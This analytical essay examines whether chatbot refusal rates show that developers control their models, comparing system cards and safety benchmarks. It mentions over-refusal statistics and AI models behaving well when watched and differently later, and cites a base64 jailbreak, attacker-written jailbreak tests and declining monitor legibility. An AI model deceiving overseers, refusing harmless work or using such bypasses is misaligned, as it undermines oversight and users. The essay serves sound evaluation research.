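Scott Alexander, who takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously, offered a different defence on his blog Astral Codex Ten in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT came out. He argued that OpenAI plainly did not want ChatGPT to produce racist statements, and that very capable people had used the best method they had, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to prevent them. Users got the statements anyway. They also got past the training with tricks that would fool no human. For example, ChatGPT would refuse to explain how to hotwire a car, then explain it if the user wrote the request in base64, a way of encoding data as plain characters. A leading company had worked hard to get the behaviour it wanted and failed. That should worry anyone who expects such companies to control much more powerful systems, whether or not they think it matters that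 a chatbot can produce racist statements.

Alexander gave three reasons to think that more of the same training would not be enough.

- **It works slowly.** Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had tried to train a story-writing model to avoid violence, and had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad responses to halve the failure rate. Alexander guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again. On that guess, ten rounds and 60,000 corrections would cut failures about a thousandfold and still leave some.
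- **Its goals conflict.** The people who rate answers want them to be helpful, true and inoffensive. ChatGPT dodged the plain fact that men are taller than women on average, apparently because it sounded offensive. Penalising one fault can push the model into another.
- **A cleverer AI could get round it.** It could behave well under observation and do something else later. ChatGPT was not capable of this, and Alexander thought OpenAI's method was unprepared for a model that was.

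He was careful not to overstate the evidence. He expected OpenAI to fix its public-relations problem, perhaps within a few years, by making chatbots about as secure as ordinary computers, which a spy agency and a few obsessives can break into but everyone else uses as intended. But he thought the approach would break down with the first AI for which a single failure would be disastrous, or the first that behaved differently when nobody was watching.

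Frequent failures are evidence that a company lacks control, but rare failures are only weak evidence that it has control, because Alexander expected failures to become rare while the deeper problem remained. His argument therefore doesn't support a developer that cites a 99 percent refusal rate as evidence of control.

The argument has also lost some of its evidence since 2022, as Alexander foresaw. Claude Fable 5.1 hardly ever failed Anthropic's tests in the consumer app, so the racist chatbot is no longer a good example. People who doubt that companies can control advanced AI now use other arguments. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction, quotes OpenAI's Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote in 2023 that current alignment techniques depend on people being able to supervise the AI and would not scale to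 superintelligence.

Narayanan, Kapoor and the philosopher Seth Lazar objected in a 2023 essay, *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, that it is silly to hold a developer responsible when a user has tricked a chatbot into producing biased text. Alexander was not assigning blame, so the objection does not quite meet his point, but it does weaken it. A chatbot that insults people at random is under much worse control than one that does so only after a user has worked at it for an hour, and most of Alexander's examples were of the second sort.

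Critics of content moderation also reply that researchers could use any forbidden behaviour to test whether training controls a model, as Redwood did with violence in fan fiction. They argue that such tests don't require policing slurs and erotica across a product with millions of users.

But testing on the public does have one advantage over testing in a laboratory, and it is unusually strong for erotica. Many people want chatbots to write pornography, and little harm follows when a chatbot writes some it was supposed to refuse, so companies and outsiders find out early and safely that the guardrails do not hold. Someone made this point half-jokingly during the same dispute over brand safety. Yu and colleagues' traffic data support the claim about demand, since sexual requests were far more common than those about self-harm. Hardly anybody asks for help with nerve agents, so a weak safeguard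 there could go unnoticed for a long time.

The warning's value depends on how the safeguards are built. If the same refusal training covers erotica and weapons, a trick that gets past the refusals for one might work on the other, though this would have to be measured. If a separate classifier covers biology, as on Claude Fable 5.1, even many successful erotica prompts provide no information about that classifier. The company also has to learn of the successes, and a user who finds a working trick may prefer to keep it quiet. A company that decides to permit erotica loses the signal.

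Even where those conditions hold, the warning comes from the cases where the model fails to refuse. A developer who wanted to share it would publish which tricks worked, on what kinds of request, and how long each took to fix. A refusal rate reduces all of that to one number, which mostly leaves readers with the impression that things are going well. The early-warning argument is a decent reason for a company to keep trying to enforce its minor rules, but it gives little reason to treat success at enforcing them as proof that the major ones will hold.

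### Protection against accidents

The 2023 essay that objected to blaming developers also contains the most careful defence of ordinary refusals. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar divide the people a chatbot might harm, or help to do harm, by how hard they are trying to get harmful output.

Safety training most benefits users who aren't trying to elicit harmful output. The essay argues that no company could sensibly have released something like ChatGPT to the public before 2021, although GPT-3 could already write homework essays. Language models readily repeated the stereotypes in their training data, and even an innocent prompt about two Muslims walking somewhere could lead GPT-3 to do so. Meta withdrew its Galactica model within days of releasing it in November 2022 because it tended to produce biased nonsense. Reinforcement learning from human feedback largely solved this problem, and an industry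 worth billions followed.

The next group is people who misuse models casually, such as a teenager who wants dozens of messages that seem to come from different people, to bully a classmate. Refusals help here because such people use finished products and rarely have the time or skill to install and alter a model. The company can also scan for known jailbreak strings and ban accounts, and none of these defences has to be perfect.

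Narayanan and colleagues think refusals are close to pointless against anyone with programming skill or a small budget. A government can train its own model. A scammer or a terrorist group can pay someone to remove the refusals from an openly released model through further training. For catastrophic risks, they advise against relying on model alignment at all until there is a fundamental breakthrough.

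This argument grants the critics' main point, so they hardly need to answer it. They might add that a toxic chatbot embarrasses its maker as well as its users, and that Narayanan and colleagues describe the fix as the foundation of a business. The benefit to users is still real, but these points make a refusal rate on ordinary prompts look more like a measure of product quality than of protection against catastrophe.

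The suicide cases expose a weaker part of the essay. Narayanan and colleagues compare a plain chatbot to a social media platform, where a single moderation failure usually does little damage, unlike in software security, where one failure can be disastrous. They acknowledge that aligned chatbots have sometimes been harmful, and that alignment can't fix a product whose whole idea is creepy. But if the Raine family's account is even roughly right, a plain chatbot can severely harm one person over a few months. Raine also fits badly into a scheme of accidents and adversaries, because OpenAI says he broke its rules, yet nobody would call him an attacker.

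*AI safety is not a model property* extended the argument. The 2023 essay had concerned people who defeat a model's training, but Narayanan and Kapoor now pointed out that much misuse requires no jailbreak. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a malicious link, which the model never sees, so a developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. They made a similar argument that most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is ordinary laboratory science, so a model guaranteed never to help one would have to refuse all help with bioengineering.

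They also observed that a developer has good reason to test its own model thoroughly for dangerous answers, because it can train them away and avoid bad press. It has no such reason to find out how much a determined team could achieve with the model's help, because it could not fix what it found and would have to admit releasing the model anyway. Developers will therefore tend to be thorough about failures that make headlines and can be fixed. Published safety figures could thus lean towards embarrassing failures without anybody intending to mislead, and without the office politics that some critics allege.

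Narayanan and Kapoor's position has changed little since. In *AI as Normal Technology* they wrote that they are "not against model alignment", which reduces harmful and biased output and slows down casual wrongdoers. But they called its weakness against misuse inherent and unlikely to be fixed, and wanted the main defences placed at the points attackers target, such as email filters against phishing and screening by the companies that supply biological materials. Their 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI dangerous enough to justify barring companies from selling some products. They answered that openly released models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so restrictions gain little time. They would put the effort into resilience, meaning society's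 ability to withstand and recover from attacks.

In 2024 they wrote confidently that information on creating pathogens was readily available on the internet and that the hard part was the laboratory work. Anthropic's later judgment that Mythos 5.1 has reached its CB-1 threshold casts doubt on that, and the 2026 essay acknowledges that AI may lower some barriers to information. Yet Anthropic's decision to reserve direct access to Mythos for vetted users fits their reasoning fairly well, because vetting supplies some of the context that a model cannot get from a prompt.

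## How developers report ordinary refusals and weapons safeguards

System cards are public, so anyone can check whether developers let readers mistake ordinary refusals for protection against catastrophic misuse. This criticism applies fairly well to what OpenAI said about GPT-4 in 2023. By 2026 it applies to the opening summaries of some cards, but not to the chapters that follow.

### One number for everything

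When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content, meaning anything the company's policy forbade. The announcement did not break the figure down by subject. The figure was also relative, so it could describe very different response rates. If GPT-3.5 answered 50 of every 100 forbidden requests, GPT-4 would have answered 9. If GPT-3.5 answered 5, GPT-4 would have answered about 1.

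OpenAI covered weapons separately in GPT-4's system card, describing what outside experts had obtained from an early version of the model about conventional and unconventional weapons. But that part of the card consisted of findings and examples, and OpenAI put the 82 percent figure in the launch announcement instead.

Two months later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that GPT-4 was more likely to refuse harmful requests than any other widely deployed model of similar capability. Few companies had such a model at the time, so he was comparing GPT-4 with only a few others. He did not say which harmful requests he meant. Altman also urged the senators to license the most powerful models, so a listener could easily have taken "harmful" to mean dangerous on a large scale. Both statements may well have been true, but they were too broad to show how GPT-4 handled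 a question about a pathogen.

### Separate chapters

Developers now report ordinary refusals and weapons safeguards in different parts of the card. In the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026, OpenAI reports the ordinary categories in section 4, "Model Safety", starting on page 7 of the PDF. The weapons safeguards are in section 10, "Preparedness", which starts on page 71 and is named after the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm.

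| Model and date of card | Ordinary refusals | Weapons safeguards | Tested with outer safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | section 4 | section 2 (chemical and biological), section 3 (cyber) | ordinary refusals |
| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | section 3 | section 7 | ordinary refusals, jailbreaks |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | section 4 | section 10 | ordinary refusals, jailbreaks, biology refusals |

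Anthropic reports its weapons tests first. The June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, like the one for Opus 5, puts tests for help with known biological weapons in section 2. OpenAI has since moved toward this order. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, puts the Preparedness assessment right after the overview and short notes on training and internal use. Mowshowitz's (2026) section-by-section review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists the assessment as section 2.

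The order matters because few people read these documents to the end. Mowshowitz, who reviews most of the major ones, says he tries to skip the parts that look as expected. A reader who stopped after 50 pages of the Astra card would have seen plenty about self-harm but only some jailbreak results on the safeguards against biological weapons.

"Safeguards off" also means different things in different tests. For Astra, OpenAI ran its teenage-safety tests with the protections for under-18s on. It also tested conversations about self-harm and violence with and without a system that collects warning signs across a user's chats. Anthropic turns off its real-time probes and later monitoring for the ordinary tests of Opus 5, but repeats those tests with the consumer app's system prompt.

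The two kinds of test can also use different model settings. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, OpenAI explains that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting a product offers, because most people use the model that way. It runs tests of dangerous abilities at the highest setting, to find the upper limit of what the model can do. Both choices are sensible, but the ordinary refusal scores then give little idea of how well the model refuses when a user asks it to think for longer.

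### What the ordinary categories contain

The August card has a typical table of ordinary refusals. Each score is the percentage of test conversations in which the model produced nothing that OpenAI's policy disallows. GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's previous model, and Luna is the smaller of the two new ones.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
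| Violent illicit behaviour | 96.7% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 98.7% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Extremism | 94.3% | 90.6% | 92.5% |
| Hate | 96.5% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 93.7% | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| Gore | 82.7% | 76.5% | 86.5% |
| Sexual content | 97.0% | 91.4% | 97.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 93.9% | 92.2% | 96.6% |

None of the table's eight rows covers biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The closest is violent illicit behaviour. OpenAI gives no average for the table, so no figure in it could be mistaken for a weapons score.

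Gore and sexual content, the categories critics would most readily call brand safety, are the two where Sol did worse than its predecessor by a margin OpenAI considers statistically significant. These declines seem at odds with the claim that OpenAI is preoccupied with avoiding embarrassment, but they are weak evidence either way, because low scores on these deliberately hard tests partly reflect which conversations OpenAI picked. OpenAI also says a separate control keeps graphic erotica from reaching users, so OpenAI, at least, does not reserve its outer safeguards for weapons.

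Some of the test sets seem to be small. The extremism scores of 94.3, 92.5 and 90.6 percent match passing 50, 49 and 48 of 53 conversations, and the hate scores are consistent with a set of 57. If that is right, Sol passed only two fewer extremism conversations than its predecessor, and it makes sense that OpenAI doesn't count the drop as significant.

OpenAI also reported that Sol did worse than the model it replaced on a harder test of self-harm, in which a simulated user keeps the conversation going and a grader checks every reply. Sol's replies were acceptable 90.1 percent of the time, against 96.7 percent for the earlier model, a significant difference. OpenAI released Sol anyway. It said that it had not seen an increase in bad replies about self-harm when it tried the model on live traffic, and that it would look into the mismatch. This disclosure counts against the view that companies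 publish only flattering refusal figures.

### The biology table in the Astra card

OpenAI treats Astra as High in biological and chemical capability. Under the Preparedness Framework, a High model can give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known severe threat. The next level, Critical, covers models that could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat or could carry out the whole process without human intervention.

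OpenAI tested Astra's biology refusals on prompts from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), real traffic, and synthetic examples that it had kept out of training. It sorted the prompts by how dangerous an answer would be.

| Biology prompts | What counts as success | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | a safe response | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
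| Dual use | a safe response | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Benign | no over-refusal | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Out of 1,000 severe biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol would have given an unsafe response to 57 and Astra to 2. OpenAI's reporting here is close to what the critics have asked for, because it covers biology alone, separates severe prompts from merely sensitive ones, and gives the over-refusal rate in the same table. The improvement came with more over-refusal, as Astra wrongly refused 22 of every 1,000 harmless biology questions, twice as many as Sol.

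Sol shows a similar tradeoff in the other direction. Compared with GPT-5.5 Thinking, it was slightly worse on severe prompts and far better at answering ordinary biologists. The benign results suggest that OpenAI loosened a model that refused too much, though the severe results alone would look like a lapse.

OpenAI can also make Astra's refusals stricter for users it considers risky. The model scores 97.7 percent at that setting, below the 99.8 percent for severe prompts, presumably because the stricter rules cover more dual-use requests and so give the model more ways to fail.

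The table describes the model alone, without the classifiers that block dangerous answers in the product. OpenAI trains the refusals separately from those classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. It also tests the classifiers separately, and says that the monitor that makes the final blocking decision performs about as well as it did for GPT-5.5. Astra's gains in biology therefore seem to come mostly from the model. Either layer can still fail without the other. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests about evading screening when the classifiers were off. OpenAI then fixed the problem.

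The Astra card includes a second test with severe biology prompts, and the results are very different. OpenAI had attacker models write jailbreak prompts and measured how often each GPT model refused to help.

| Jailbreak prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
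| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol handled 94.3 percent of severe biology prompts safely in one test and 10.3 percent in another, and either figure could fairly appear in a headline as its refusal rate for biological weapons. OpenAI says low scores are expected for older models because the attackers wrote the prompts to get past them. To check that Astra had not just learned the attackers' habits, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker not used in training. It also warns that some of GPT-6 Luna's high scores may come from a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

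When OpenAI tests Astra's abilities, the model gets no marks for declining a question about laboratory technique, which can make it look less capable than it is. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. On 60 questions about the hands-on knowledge behind biological weapons, Astra scored 63.3 percent without this adjustment and 90 percent with it. OpenAI's warning threshold was 80 percent. The adjusted score is an upper limit, since Astra may not have known the answers it withheld. But without the adjustment, better refusals would have made Astra look safer on a test meant to measure its ability.

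OpenAI sometimes wants a lower refusal rate for cyberattack requests. Through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders, Astra completed 92 percent of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that attackers could use a flaw. With the ordinary safeguards, it completed 2.4 percent. A single refusal rate for "cyber" would combine these two groups of users and so would not accurately describe either.

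Some evidence on the most serious risks will never appear in a card. OpenAI describes the safeguards chapter as a public summary of an internal report. The company tests its biological safeguards against a framework drawn from three detailed scenarios, each with its own pathogen and type of attacker. It has shown the scenarios only to selected outsiders because they might help someone build a weapon. The reason for secrecy is defensible, but readers have to trust OpenAI's judgment about what counts as "severe".

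### Anthropic's pooled rate

Anthropic comes closest to reporting the merged figure that critics describe. Its main result for ordinary refusals is a single harmless response rate across 16 policy areas, which for Claude Opus 5 is 96.34 percent through the bare API and 98.54 percent in the consumer app. It also reports separate results for child safety and for suicide and self-harm, but the main table does not show how the 16 areas differ.

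Opus 5 had the lowest API score of the five models in that table. Anthropic traced the gap mainly to questions about illegal drugs and disordered eating, where the model sometimes gave more practical detail than it should have, such as personal numeric targets for someone with an eating disorder. Because these everyday harms moved the pooled rate, the drop was not evidence of weaker protection against weapons, nor would a rise have been evidence of stronger protection.

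Anthropic rests its case on weapons on different evidence. It treats Opus 5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and lists the protections it applies in response:

- classifiers that work in real time
- controls on who gets an exemption from them
- rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and a plan for responding quickly
- security against theft of the model

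Anthropic believes these safeguards make the risk of catastrophe "low but still not negligible", and refers readers to its separate Risk Report, which covers all of its models. Anthropic's summary of the findings gives no percentage to compare with OpenAI's 99.8%.

To test its protection against cyberattacks, Anthropic attacks the whole system with the outer safeguards on. An AI attacker gets 400 calls to the protected model, learns when the safeguards have blocked it, and can go back and try another route. Contractors also attacked the system, and one firm completed a single task in about 100 hours, with a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work on other tasks. These tests come much closer to measuring protection than a harmless response rate does, and Anthropic reports them in a separate chapter. Readers of both chapters can easily tell the two kinds of evidence apart, but someone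 who only hears that Claude is "96 percent harmless" could confuse them.

Developers also discourage comparing scores from different cards. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic notes that the scores of older models differ from those in earlier cards because it routinely updates its tests. OpenAI likewise warns that its policies, graders and data change. Outsiders can therefore compare models reliably only within a single table compiled by the developer.

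### Summaries against bodies

Anthropic's Opus 5 system card opens with a summary, the part most readers will see. The summary discusses catastrophic risks, including chemical and biological weapons, separately from ordinary harmful requests, which it covers last, after cyberattacks.

The summary's paragraph on ordinary refusals is accurate but gentle. Anthropic writes that Opus 5 performs comparably to Opus 4.8, the earlier model in its class, and has high harmless response rates. In the body, unsafe responses through the API rose from about 25 to about 37 in every 1,000, more than the margins of error can explain. The summary also says, correctly, that behaviour in longer conversations was in line with Opus 4.8. On suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 did a little better, with 69 percent of API conversations appropriate throughout, against 61 percent. But comparing the model only with its predecessor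 doesn't show that it still mishandled about three in ten of these difficult conversations.

The Astra summary is a better test of the critics' charge. OpenAI opens the card with seven points that it calls the most important things to know about the safety of the launch. It also published them on their own, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), so some readers will have seen nothing else. The points cover:

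1. Astra's cyber capability, which is the first to reach OpenAI's Critical level
2. resistance to jailbreaks
3. better alignment, meaning that the model stays within what it has permission to do
4. monitoring for misaligned behaviour
5. a decline in how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning
6. behaviour in browsers and workplaces
7. safer behaviour in "higher-risk scenarios"

None of the points mentions biology or the High rating. Someone worried about biological weapons would probably look to the seventh point and conclude that OpenAI had dealt with them there.

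In the body of the card, OpenAI uses "higher risk scenarios" to mean conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger, so the model has to recognize it from the whole exchange. These are serious matters, but the tests don't cover pathogens.

In the seventh point, OpenAI also says Astra achieved a "Pareto improvement", meaning it handled unsafe requests better without refusing more harmless ones. That may be true on the ordinary tests, which the claim is about, but it isn't true for biology. In the biology table, Astra handled unsafe requests much better but refused more harmless ones, as OpenAI acknowledges there.

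Even so, OpenAI did not inflate its record on biology, since it left out a favorable result. Unsafe answers to severe prompts fell from 57 to 2 in every 1,000, which would have made a strong eighth point. The jailbreak result for biology is even more impressive, but OpenAI only alludes to it in the second point, without mentioning biology. A company that wanted ordinary refusals to stand in for weapons safeguards would have had no reason to omit the actual weapons figures.

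OpenAI openly reports Astra's High biology rating in section 10, along with the test results behind it. It also used the summary's fifth point to disclose that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, which is worse news than an unchanged biology rating. GPT-5.6 was already rated High in biology and the Critical cyber rating was new, so the most likely explanation is that OpenAI filled the summary with what had changed.

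OpenAI took a step backwards in September, when it left its biology and chemistry rating off the front of the card as it released a more capable model. It had given the High rating before its list of the most important points when it introduced GPT-5.6 in July, and again in the introduction to the August update. By November, the Preparedness assessment was back near the front. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High for biology and chemistry that month.

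The omission did more harm than a missing line usually would because the summary's wording was so general. "Higher-risk scenarios" and "unsafe requests" could include biological weapons, and readers have to go to the body to learn that they don't. "Disallowed content" and "harmful requests" were just as broad in 2023. In 2026, unlike in 2023, the body has the answer, and OpenAI could have put it in the summary in two sentences: Astra is still rated High for biology. It gives far fewer unsafe answers to severe biology prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but wrongly refuses about twice as many harmless ones.

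## What a single refusal score hides

Readers of the Astra card can find the biology figures in section 10, but they could not work them out from a total refusal score alone. A total can improve while the model gets worse at refusing weapons requests when most of the prompts cover ordinary harms, as they do in the best-known public tests.

### How a total can rise while weapons refusals fall

Take an invented test with 950 ordinary prompts, on subjects such as slurs, fraud and erotica, and 50 prompts about weapons of mass destruction.

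| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts refused | 931 of 950 (98%) | 950 of 950 (100%) |
| Weapons prompts refused | 30 of 50 (60%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| All prompts refused | 961 of 1,000 (96.1%) | 965 of 1,000 (96.5%) |

Model B has the better score, so its developer could truthfully announce an improvement on Model A, even though Model B fails to refuse 35 weapons prompts, compared with 20 for Model A.

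The overall refusal rate is the average of the category rates, weighted by each category's share of the prompts. From A to B, the ordinary rate rises by 2 points, which adds 1.9 points to the overall rate because ordinary prompts are 95 percent of the set. The weapons rate falls by 30 points, but weapons prompts are only 5 percent of the set, so this subtracts 1.5 points. The overall rate therefore rises by 0.4 points. Even if a model went from refusing every weapons prompt to answering all of them, its overall rate would fall by only 5 points.

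Model B's lead in the total score is four prompts in a thousand, which is probably noise, and a rerun with fresh prompts could easily reverse it. The total hides a gap of 15 prompts in 50 on weapons, which is very unlikely to be luck.

### Ways to repair the score, and their price

Reporting each category separately would show which model is worse on weapons, because readers would see 60 percent beside 30 percent. But each category's score would be less precise than the overall score. With only 50 weapons prompts, Model A's 60 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Cutting that to 5 points would take roughly 370 prompts, which specialists have to write and which the developer may not be able to publish. A long table also lets a company quote whichever row it likes.

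Another fix is to weight failures by severity. If one weapons failure counts as much as ten ordinary ones, Model A has 219 penalty points out of a possible 1,450 and Model B has 350, which gives them scores of 84.9 and 75.9 percent. Model A scores higher at any weight above about 1.3, so people can rank these two models without agreeing on the exact weight.

When models are closer, the choice of weight can decide which one ranks higher. Suppose Model C refuses 940 ordinary prompts and 29 weapons prompts. It beats Model A if a weapons failure counts as less than nine ordinary failures, and loses if it counts as more. The person who chooses the weight may work for the company that made one of the models. Weighting also makes the score harder to interpret, because 84.9 percent is no longer the share of prompts that the model refused.

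A developer could instead publish only its lowest category score, which is 60 for A and 30 for B. Improving the easy categories would not raise that figure. But the category with the lowest score may not be the most serious one. In the table of ordinary refusals that OpenAI published in August, gore had the lowest score for all three models, so this method would have reported only the gore scores. Adding a category can lower the published figure but never raise it, which penalises developers who test more widely.

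Publishing a weapons figure next to the ordinary total, as OpenAI in effect did for Astra, avoids most of this. It is less convenient for a leaderboard, which is sorted by one column.

### What HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate count

Three widely used public tests show how small the share for weapons can be.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists 510 "behaviours" that a public chatbot should not carry out, of which 400 use text alone and 110 include an image. One of its seven subject categories combines chemical and biological weapons with illegal drugs, and none is devoted to nuclear or radiological weapons. By the item counts in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), the combined category has 56 text items, or 14 percent of the text set. The weapons share must be lower, since some of the 56 concern drugs.

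Copyright has 100 text items, so declining to recite a novel or a song lyric counts for more in the text total than everything about chemical and biological weapons. On other items, a model fails if it makes even a clumsy attempt at the harmful task, but on copyright items it fails only if it reproduces the protected text. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models failed the copyright items more often, and suspect that smaller models could not recall the text. A weak model may therefore get a better safety score because it remembers less.

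HarmBench's main result is the attack success rate:

ASR = (number of attempts that produce the behaviour) / (number of attempts)

A lower rate is better, and every behaviour has the same weight. Mazeika and colleagues also broke the results down by subject. Averaged over many models, the rates were fairly similar across categories, but individual models differed a lot. The overall rate is therefore a reasonable summary of models in general but a poor guide to any particular one.

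*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* reports results for three configurations of Mistral-Large on HarmBench's 300 non-copyright text items. The most compliant configuration complied with 35 percent of requests overall, but its rate was 72.3 percent for misinformation, 26.8 percent for chemical and biological items and 4 percent for harassment. The other two each complied with 2 of the 56 chemical and biological items, even though their overall rates were 14 and 20.7 percent. Most of that gap came from cybercrime.

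Researchers often shrink the test further to save money. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) used a random sample of 50 text behaviours for some of its experiments, including 13 copyright items and 8 chemical or biological ones. With eight items, one changed answer moves the chemical and biological rate by 12.5 percentage points.

A "HarmBench score" can come from different versions of the test. The original wraps requests in jailbreaks and other attacks, while Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard sends each request directly. Stanford AIMS's catalogue page *HarmBench* uses the leaderboard's results and lists the direct version as saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes models well.

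*SORRY-Bench* contains few prompts about biological and nuclear weapons because it gives every category the same number of prompts. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) examined ten earlier datasets and found that fraud, sexual content and stereotypes were heavily represented, while self-harm was nearly three times rarer. They responded with 44 categories of ten prompts each. Biological and nuclear weapons share one category with drugs, guns and ordinary bombs, so that category supplies at most 10 of the 440 prompts, or 2.3 percent. A few related prompts appear in other categories, including one under "Military Use" about where to drop nuclear bombs.

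"Religion Promotion" also has ten prompts, including one that asks for a tweet in favour of Christianity. Giving every category the same number of prompts corrects the old imbalance, but it also gives a missionary tweet the same weight as a weapons recipe. Five categories cover advice that a chatbot may be unqualified to give, such as help with a lease, and fifteen more cover subjects on which developers' policies differ. These twenty categories make up 200 of the 440 prompts. Xie and colleagues report the fulfilment rate, the share of all requests that the model carries out, so a company that forbids legal advice scores better than one that allows it.

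Xie and colleagues intended users to ignore categories they consider harmless, and published results by category. Readers who sort the categories this way can learn a good deal, but ten prompts per category are too few to show much about any one category.

The industry consortium MLCommons built the largest of these tests. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an official set of 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards. One hazard, "indiscriminate weapons," makes up 8.3 percent of the prompts and includes high-yield explosives as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

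| Test | Prompts counted | Weapons of mass destruction | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, text items | 400 | under 14% (category includes drugs) | share of attempts that succeed |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | about 2% at most (category includes drugs and guns) | share of requests fulfilled |
| AILuminate | 12,000 | about 8% (category includes high-yield explosives) | grade from Poor to Excellent |

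AILuminate's overall grade starts from the violation rate, the share of all responses that break the rules. MLCommons divides that rate by the rate for a reference system, which is based on the two best performers among small models that anyone can download. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", and a ratio of 3 or more earns "Poor". "Excellent" requires a violation rate of 0.1 percent or less, which allows 12 bad answers out of 12,000, whatever their subject.

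Suppose 3 percent of the reference system's responses are unacceptable. A system that gave unacceptable responses to 500 of the 1,000 weapons prompts, and to no other prompts, would have a rate of 4.2 percent. That is about 1.4 times the reference rate, so the system would be graded "Good".

AILuminate also gives a grade for each hazard, and this system would almost certainly get "Poor" for weapons. MLCommons' results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, shows one grade for each system and links to the details. Ghosh and colleagues want a single top grade so that people without technical training can decide such things as whether to buy a system. A single grade is sensible for a company choosing a customer-service chatbot, for which the weapons grade may hardly matter, but it is a bad basis for judging whether a model could help a terrorist.

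The rules also count very different failures equally. An answer about when and where to vote that lacks a disclaimer adds as much to the violation rate as instructions for nerve gas. Ghosh and colleagues say they did not develop their categories to assess the risk of actual harm.

Broad categories can obscure differences between harms even before anyone calculates a score. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) sorts harmful content into 25 types in five groups. The largest group, "Safety Harms and Toxicity", includes both profanity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A company that reports refusals by type would keep these separate, but one that reports by group would combine them in a single figure.

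Some newer projects avoid the problem by leaving ordinary harms out of the score. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists chemical and biological misuse separately for each model. A single jailbreak attempt on Google's Gemini 4 Neon has a 5.7 percent chance of succeeding for chemical weapons and 6.2 percent for biological ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, ranks models only by how much an attacker would have to spend to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

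### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, launched a safety index on December 1, 2026, that meets the critics about halfway. As Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains, the index combines five tests:

- FORTRESS-AA, based on a public test that covers weapons of mass destruction and explosives, terrorism and political violence, and crime and fraud
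- CyberSecEval-AA, on cyberattacks
- Iris Safety-AA
- OR-Bench-AA, based on a public test of over-refusal
- AA-Safety-Adversarial, the company's own test of whether refusals survive common jailbreak techniques

The index is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. The refusal rate has the larger weight.

Suppose, for example, that a weighted average counted refusals of harmful requests twice as much as answers to harmless ones. A model that refused everything would have a refusal rate of 100 and a compliance rate of 0, and would score 67. A model that refused 90 percent of harmful requests and answered 90 percent of harmless ones would score 90, so refusing everything would no longer earn the highest score.

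Artificial Analysis began with harms that are "near universally condemned" and have no legitimate use. Its industry partners, including NVIDIA and Microsoft, identified the ones that concerned them most. Its list of risks covers self-harm, child safety, offensive hacking and weapons of mass destruction. The company left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response to them is a matter of judgment, and data privacy because it depends so much on context. It plans to add such subjects later.

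The index does not cover vulgar jokes or song lyrics, so a developer cannot raise its position by refusing them. This answers much of the critics' complaint that companies count prudishness as safety.

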